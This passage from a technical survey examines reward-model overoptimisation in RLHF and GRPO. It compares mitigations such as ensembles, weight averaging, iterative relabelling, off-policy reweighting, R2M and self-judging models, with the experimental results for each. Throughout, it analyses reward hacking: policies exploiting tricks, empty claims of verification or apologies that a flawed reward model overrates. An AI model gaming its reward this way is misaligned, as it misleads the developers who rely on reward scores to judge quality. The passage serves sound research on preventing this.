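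They used GRPO to train the reward model, rewarding it for matching human preferences. Their main experiments measured benchmark accuracy, which is a poor predictor of how a reward model holds up when a policy trains against it for hundreds of steps. A judge that only names a winner can cause another kind of error in GRPO. If it compares each of eight answers with a reference and wrongly prefers just one, that answer gets the maximum advantage of 2.65.

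### Costs and evidence compared

| Method | Errors it can reduce | Extra cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Those that differ between reward models | Several trainings; several scores per answer | Delayed or reduced overoptimisation with PPO |
| Weight averaging | The same, plus memorised label mistakes | Several trainings; one score per answer | Delayed collapse with REINFORCE; 60.7% win rate in Fu and colleagues' PPO test |
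| Fixed cap or sigmoid | Extremely high scores | Almost none | Helped PPO; smaller benefit with GRPO |
| Length penalty | One known bias | Almost none | With GRPO, shorter answers but more overconfidence |
| Adversarial training | Exploits found in advance | An extra policy run and new labels | Indirect, from Atari agents |
| Reference answer | Wrong results that look convincing | A correct answer for every prompt | With GRPO, collapse after about 120 steps |
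| Reasoning before scoring | Faults that a quick reading misses | Hundreds of times more scoring time | Higher benchmark accuracy |

Weight averaging probably gives the most benefit for the resources it takes, since it raised the win rate in Fu and colleagues' test from 0.1% to 60.7% without slowing down scoring. A developer can also apply a sigmoid to the averaged model's scores.

Ensembles, weight averaging and reshaping all reuse what the reward models learned from the original preference data. If every reward model learned from that data to overrate lists, none of these methods will reveal the error. Detecting it requires new information, such as labels on an attacking policy's answers.

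## Does updating the reward model restore its reliability?

Updating a reward model can restore much of its reliability for a while if the update uses correct labels for the answers the policy now writes. Several recent methods update the reward model without such labels. These methods cost less, but a reward model that already overrates some type of answer can carry that error into its own training data.

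### Why developers began to collect new comparisons

Bai and colleagues (2022), at Anthropic, trained a chat assistant and updated both its reward model and its policy about once a week with new human comparisons. According to Wolf and colleagues, Bai's team did this because the reward model was unreliable at high scores, where it had little data. At the start of reinforcement learning, a policy rarely writes two excellent answers to the same prompt, so the first data set contains few comparisons between excellent answers, which the reward model must judge correctly once the policy has improved.

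Meta's developers wrote in their report on the chat model Llama 2 (2023) that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike its training data. They therefore had people compare answers from the latest version of the model before each new round of training.

### Four rounds with fresh labels

Wolf and colleagues measured how much such rounds help, using a gold model in place of human judges. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. The researchers then trained a new proxy, always from the same pretrained checkpoint, and ran PPO against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

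They varied how much each round inherited from earlier ones:

| What carries over | Options | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only; all rounds pooled; an equal sample from each round | All rounds pooled |
| Reward model | Latest; mean score of all; lowest score of all; averaged weights | No clear winner at 70 million parameters |
| Policy's starting point | Original policy; latest policy; a blend of earlier weights | Original policy |

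With the first proxy, the gold score fell below zero after the policy's KL divergence reached about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high KL divergence, whichever data the proxy was trained on, as long as the policy restarted from its original weights. Pooling all the data gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

The version that used only the latest comparisons helps to separate the effect of fresh labels from the effect of extra labels, which the experiment with VerifyRM could not do. Its proxy learned from 1,000 comparisons in every round, no more than the first proxy had, and still led to a much better policy, so fresh labels helped by themselves. Pooling also increased the amount of data, to 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round. Gao and colleagues had found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little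 better than chance, so some of the benefit of pooling probably came simply from having more data.

Gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every version. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores after rescaling both to the same mean and spread. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence. New labels kept the proxy reliable over a greater distance, but the policy could still move beyond it.

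Combining old reward models was a weaker substitute for pooling their data. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging all the models' scores gave no significant gain over using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, using the mean or worst-case score came close to matching the results of pooling the data by the fourth round.

### A damaged policy may not recover

A better reward model may not repair a policy that an earlier one has damaged. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead of restarting, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's answers had become too uniform after so much training. Starting each round from a blend of earlier weights improved results steadily on average, but the seeds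 that had overoptimised most could not recover.

GRPO has the same difficulty, because it can reinforce only answers that appear in a group. Suppose all but one in 1,000 answers include an empty claim of verification. A corrected reward model would score the exception highest, but only 0.8% of groups of eight would contain one, and only 6% of groups of 64. In the remaining groups, every answer makes the claim, so the correction cancels when GRPO compares them. The policy would therefore learn from the correction very slowly at first.

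Restarting avoids this problem but discards the policy's earlier training. The four rounds in this experiment took 24,000 PPO steps, but the final policy was trained for only 6,000 of them. Restarting also limits how much the policy can improve, however good the reward model becomes.

### Iterative GRPO makes different choices

Shao and colleagues' iterative GRPO continues from the latest policy and replays only 10% of the old data. In Wolf and colleagues' fourth round, three quarters of the pooled comparisons came from earlier rounds. The worst version in Wolf and colleagues' overall comparison also continued from the latest policy, and it trained its proxy on an equal sample from each round, which is probably more old data than iterative GRPO keeps.

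This is a reason to test iterative GRPO carefully, but the settings differ too much to draw a conclusion about it. Wolf and colleagues used PPO with a KL coefficient of only 0.0001 and let each round run far into overoptimisation. Continuing from the latest policy failed because that policy was already damaged. If a GRPO round ends while quality is still rising, the next round does not start from a damaged policy. Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics, where a rule could check the labels for their reward model, whereas Wolf and colleagues trained a small Pythia policy to follow general instructions, using proxy reward models trained on very little data.

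The two-round gain in *DeepSeekMath* is also inconclusive, because the damage in the smaller experiment became clear only from the second round on. A fair test would run iterative GRPO for at least four rounds, with and without restarts, and with different amounts of old data.

### Reweighting the old labels

New comparisons are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues looked for a way to adapt the reward model with the labels it already has. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, gives more weight to old pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy that wrote the training answers and $\pi_i$ the current one. The weight of a pair is

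$$w(q,a_w,a_l) = \frac{\pi_i(a_w \mid q)}{\pi_1(a_w \mid q)} \times \frac{\pi_i(a_l \mid q)}{\pi_1(a_l \mid q)}$$

If the policy has become three times as likely to write one answer and twice as likely to write the other, the pair counts six times in the Bradley–Terry loss. The weights do not involve the labels, because which of two answers a person prefers does not depend on which policy wrote them. The weighted average over old pairs then equals the ordinary average over pairs from the current policy:

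$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\varphi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}\big[\,w \cdot \ell(\varphi)\,\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one pair. With unlimited data, minimising the weighted loss would give the best reward model for the current policy, which ordinary training on the old pairs does not do when the reward model is too simple.

They retrained the reward model after every 100,000 sampled answers. Each time, they also reset PPO's critic and moved the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy, since the new reward model should be most accurate near that policy. The table shows how often another reward model, acting as the gold standard, preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer.

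| Task | Policy | Original reward model | Retrained once | Retrained twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B, with GRPO | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

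The gains are large for summaries and small for chat. Only the first row averages several seeds, so the GRPO result comes from a single run. In a separate run with the smallest policy, two further retrainings raised the win rate on summaries from 71.7% to 74.9%, but the last added only half a point.

In an ablation with one seed, about two thirds of the improvement came from moving the KL reference rather than from reweighting. Plain PPO reached 59.6%, moving the reference with the reward model still frozen reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. An earlier calculation showed that resetting the reference weakens the penalty and can take a policy past its peak. This policy was probably still short of its peak, so the weaker penalty helped. Weakening the penalty from the start also improved plain PPO, though not to the level of the full method.

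### Why reweighting soon runs out of data

The exact weights quickly become unusable. If a few pairs have enormous weights, they dominate the loss, and the rest of the data hardly counts. A common measure of the remaining information is the effective sample size, which is the number of pairs divided by the mean squared weight. With a KL divergence of $K$ nats on every prompt, Jensen's inequality gives

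$$n_{eff} \le n\,e^{-2K}$$

Ackermann and colleagues had 278,496 labelled pairs, but at a divergence of 5 nats, the effective sample would be at most 13 pairs. Their error bound reflects the same problem. It grows in proportion to the largest weight but shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs, so if the largest weight were ten times as large, offsetting it would take about a hundred times as many labels.

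They therefore flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001 (and also limited large weights separately). This makes training stable but removes most of the correction. If one pair's exact weight is $e^{100}$ times another's, flattening reduces the difference to a factor of $e^{0.1}$, or about 10%. The retrained reward model must then have learned from almost the same weighted data as the original. Some of the remaining gain may come from training a second reward model whose errors differ from the first one's. The ablation doesn't test this, because it has no run with a retrained but unweighted reward model.

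The method also cannot supply missing answers. It requires that the old policy could have written anything the current policy writes. Ackermann and colleagues point out that language models always meet this requirement because they give every possible answer some probability. But a finite data set contains only what the old policy actually wrote. If each answer had a one-in-a-million chance of containing a certain trick, a set of 66,000 pairs would have an 88% chance of containing no example. Weights can't be applied to an absent example, so the reward model would get no training signal to change its score for the trick.

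### Adding the policy's activations

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different kind of update, called R2M. R2M receives both the text of an answer and the policy's hidden states, the vectors of internal activations that the policy computes for each token.

The reward model first turns the prompt and answer into a single vector, $H$. An attention layer uses this vector to pick out relevant information from the policy's hidden states and produces a second vector, $\hat{H}$. The scoring head, a small final layer, then converts a blend of the two into a score:

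$$r = \phi\big((1-\omega_t)\,\hat{H} + \omega_t H\big)$$

The weight $\omega_t$ starts at 1 and falls during training, so the hidden states gradually gain influence. After each policy update, Huang and colleagues train the attention layer and the scoring head but leave the rest of the reward model frozen. This saves most of the time and memory that a full update would need.

The experiments tested R2M with GRPO and several controls. The chat columns below give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last column gives raw win rates for summaries.

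| Reward model | Qwen2.5-3B, chat | Llama 3 8B, chat | Pythia 2.8B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 15.5% | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Frozen | 22.7% | 29.5% | 75.2% |
| Trained on extra labelled pairs, then frozen | 22.9% | 31.5% | 66.3% |
| Hidden states added, no updates | 17.4% | 25.6% | 51.1% |
| Scoring head updated, no hidden states | 23.5% | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| R2M | 25.8% | 35.6% | 81.0% |

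R2M had the best result in every column, and neither the hidden states nor the updates produced the gain alone. Using hidden states without updates produced a worse policy than an ordinary frozen reward model. In a similar test with RLOO, replacing the hidden states with random noise also gave a worse result than the frozen reward model. Updating only the scoring head helped slightly in chat but lowered the summary score by 8 points.

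The reward model also became more accurate on a fixed test set of preferences. In the RLOO runs, its accuracy rose from 72.3% for the original to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and 78.6% with the Llama policy. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how accurate R2M was on the policy's own answers at the end of training. The comparison also stops at a planned number of samples, so it can't show whether R2M delays a collapse or prevents one.

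### Can a reward model correct itself with its own labels?

R2M uses no new human labels. Huang and colleagues label the highest-scoring answer in each group the winner and the lowest-scoring answer the loser, then train on that pair. The labels therefore come from the reward model that the update is supposed to improve.

The Bradley–Terry loss shows what this can do to a confident error. Let $\Delta$ be the winner's score minus the loser's. Then

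$$\frac{d}{d\Delta}\big[-\log\sigma(\Delta)\big] = -\,\sigma(-\Delta)$$

This is negative for every $\Delta$, so a training step on the pair always tends to widen the gap. In the earlier group of eight answers, the worthless one scored 3 and the lowest of the others scored 0.4. The worthless answer becomes the winner, and the update wrongly pushes its score further above the other's. The push is weak, about 7% of its maximum strength, because the gap is already wide.

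Self-labelling can still correct small, scattered errors, because the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in a group are easier to rank than two random answers. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, the reward model ranked 75% of random pairs correctly, but in groups of eight, its top-scoring answer is better than its bottom-scoring one about 96% of the time. Training on these mostly correct pairs may teach the attention layer something general about good answers, which could then improve the scores of answers the model had misranked. That would explain how accuracy rose without new labels.

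The calculation fails for errors that many answers share. Huang and colleagues illustrate reward hacking with a reward model that had learned to favour apologies. If apologetic answers usually score highest in their groups, the preferred answer in R2M's new training pairs will usually contain an apology. The hidden states may represent the apology clearly, but no label would indicate that it deserves a lower score. R2M can therefore correct a confident error only if what it learns from other pairs happens to outweigh what it learns from the wrong ones. A direct test would plant such a preference in the reward model and check whether updates remove it.

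R2M has another loss term that may make outliers worse. It standardises each group's scores, converts them into probabilities with a softmax, and favours low entropy, where a few answers hold most of the probability. For eight answers, an even split between high and low scores gives an entropy of 1.75, while one high score and seven equal lower ones give 1.06. The term therefore favours the pattern that produces GRPO's largest possible advantage. Huang and colleagues argue that it has no effect when all the scores are identical and that random noise cancels on average. But standardising enlarges small differences between scores here, as it does in GRPO, and averaging does not remove systematic errors.

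Some evidence suggests that labels from the policy's own answers can do harm. Ackermann and colleagues tested a method by Lang and colleagues (2024) that samples ten answers to each prompt and groups those with the same meaning. If the largest group is big enough, an answer from it becomes the winner and an answer from another group becomes the loser. A false statement that appears in seven of the ten answers would therefore win. Policies trained this way did worse than plain PPO in three of four comparisons, although those trained to write summaries also received less training.

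### Training the judge and the policy together

In some systems, the policy and the judge are the same model or two closely linked models. Whether such a judge can correct its mistakes depends on where it gets information that the policy did not produce.

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model with GRPO on three kinds of data. On mathematics and programming problems, a rule checks the model's answers. On preference data, the model scores several given answers, and its reward depends on how well its ranking agrees with the recorded one. On open-ended instructions, the model writes eight answers and scores them itself, and those scores are the rewards.

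For the preference data, the reward is Kendall's $\tau$. With $s$ for the model's scores and $g$ for the recorded ranks of $N$ answers, it is

$$\tau = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{sign}\big[(s_i-s_j)(g_i-g_j)\big]$$

This score equals 1 if every pair agrees and −1 if every pair disagrees. With three answers and one pair out of order, it is 1/3. URPO gets new ground-truth information from these recorded rankings and from the rule checks, but not from the open-ended instructions. Lu and colleagues leave those instructions out for the first 100 steps to give the judge a sound start.

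Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, URPO scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval and averaged 35.7 on mathematics, compared with 42.2 and 32.7 for GRPO with a separate frozen judge of the same type. URPO also scored higher on AlpacaEval with two other base models, though its mathematics average was slightly lower with one of them. These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of updating the judge, because URPO's policy also learned directly from the preference data. A useful control would freeze a copy of the URPO judge after the first 100 steps and use it for the rest of the run.

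In an ablation, the model trained on rule-checked problems and self-scored instructions, but no preference data, scored 62.4 on RewardBench, a test of judging ability. The untrained base model scored 57.2 and the separate judge 83.6. Lu and colleagues conclude that a base model probably needs human preference data to become a reliable judge.

URPO's headline RewardBench score of 85.2 came from training on preference data and rule-checked problems, without self-scored instructions. This is evidence that learning to reason can improve judging, but not that a judge improves by scoring its own answers. Training on preference data and self-scored instructions gave a score of 84.7, about one point above the separate judge.

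Kimi K2 (2025), a large language model from Moonshot AI, uses a critic that, unlike PPO's, is a judge and compares the policy's answers against written criteria. During reinforcement learning, the developers keep updating the critic on the policy's latest answers to problems that a rule can check. The rule therefore supplies new information about which answers are correct, and the developers rely on the critic's better judgement of checkable answers carrying over to essays and advice. It may carry over for skills such as spotting a contradiction, but a rule that checks arithmetic gives no direct evidence about whether an essay is too flattering.

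DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), from DeepSeek-AI, trains a verifier to find faults in mathematical proofs and uses its scores to train a proof writer. Experts scored the first proofs used to train the verifier. A second check tests whether the faults the verifier reports are real. As the writer improves, it produces proofs that are harder to judge, and these become new training data for the verifier. In the last rounds, the developers replaced the experts' labels with the combined results of many automatic checks.

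Repeated checks can produce better labels than a single check, because a flaw that is hard to find is often easy to confirm once found. If each check independently finds a flaw 30% of the time, eight checks find it at least once 94% of the time. But if the verifier cannot recognise the flaw, more checks will not help. This risk is smaller in mathematics, where each step of a proof either follows from the previous ones or does not, than in advice or style, where no comparable standard could confirm a reported flaw.

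### What updating costs

New labels are the most obvious expense. Pooling them with earlier labels also increases the training data each round. With 1,000 new comparisons per round, four reward models trained on pooled data process a total of 10,000 comparisons, compared with 4,000 if each uses only the latest round. The developer also needs separate labels to audit each new reward model, because its accuracy on the pairs it was trained on is weak evidence of how well it will judge the policy's next answers.

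Updating can also make a reward model forget. Suppose each round adds 5,000 new pairs, and 500 pairs in the first round train the reward model to give a trick a low score. The policy then stops using the trick, so later rounds add no more examples of it. If old pairs make up a tenth of the training set and come equally from all earlier rounds, only about 14 of the 500 will appear in the fifth round. Pooling the pairs from every round would keep all 500. If the reward model stops giving the trick a low score, the policy can learn it again.

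Updating the reward model also changes the scores that the policy is trained to maximize. This is less of a problem for GRPO than for PPO in one respect, because a constant shift in the scores cancels out of GRPO's advantages, while PPO's critic has to relearn its predictions. Ackermann and colleagues found that retraining the reward model every 10,000 samples worked much worse than retraining it every 100,000, and they suspect that the critic was the cause. GRPO, which has no critic, might therefore tolerate more frequent updates, but they did not test this.

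Repeated updates may also never converge. Wolf and colleagues connect their experiment to the theory of *performative prediction*, which studies models that change the data they will later have to predict. A reward model is stable if optimising a policy against it and then retraining it on that policy's answers produces the same reward model. Known results guarantee that retraining converges to a stable reward model only if a small change in the reward model causes a small change in the policy's answers, a condition PPO does not generally meet. GRPO can be especially sensitive because it enlarges small differences between scores. If half of a group scores 0.50 and the other half 0.51, changing the 0.51 to 0.49 reverses the sign of every advantage.

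A cycle could arise with the earlier example of a reward model that can only score length. After training mostly on short answers, it favours longer ones, so the policy writes overlong answers. If the reward model is then retrained mostly on those, it favours shorter ones, and the policy returns to answers that are too short. Training on equal amounts of short and overlong answers removes the preference and ends the cycle, but a reward model this simple still can't guide the policy to the right length.

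The reward model and the policy may also come to share a mistake. If both treat a common misconception as fact, the policy states it, the reward model rewards it, and every update that relies on their own output strengthens the agreement. Freezing the reward model stops the policy's answers from adding new errors to it, but does not prevent shared mistakes. A developer who updates the reward model needs a continuing source of labels that neither model produced, including labels for answers on which the two models already agree.
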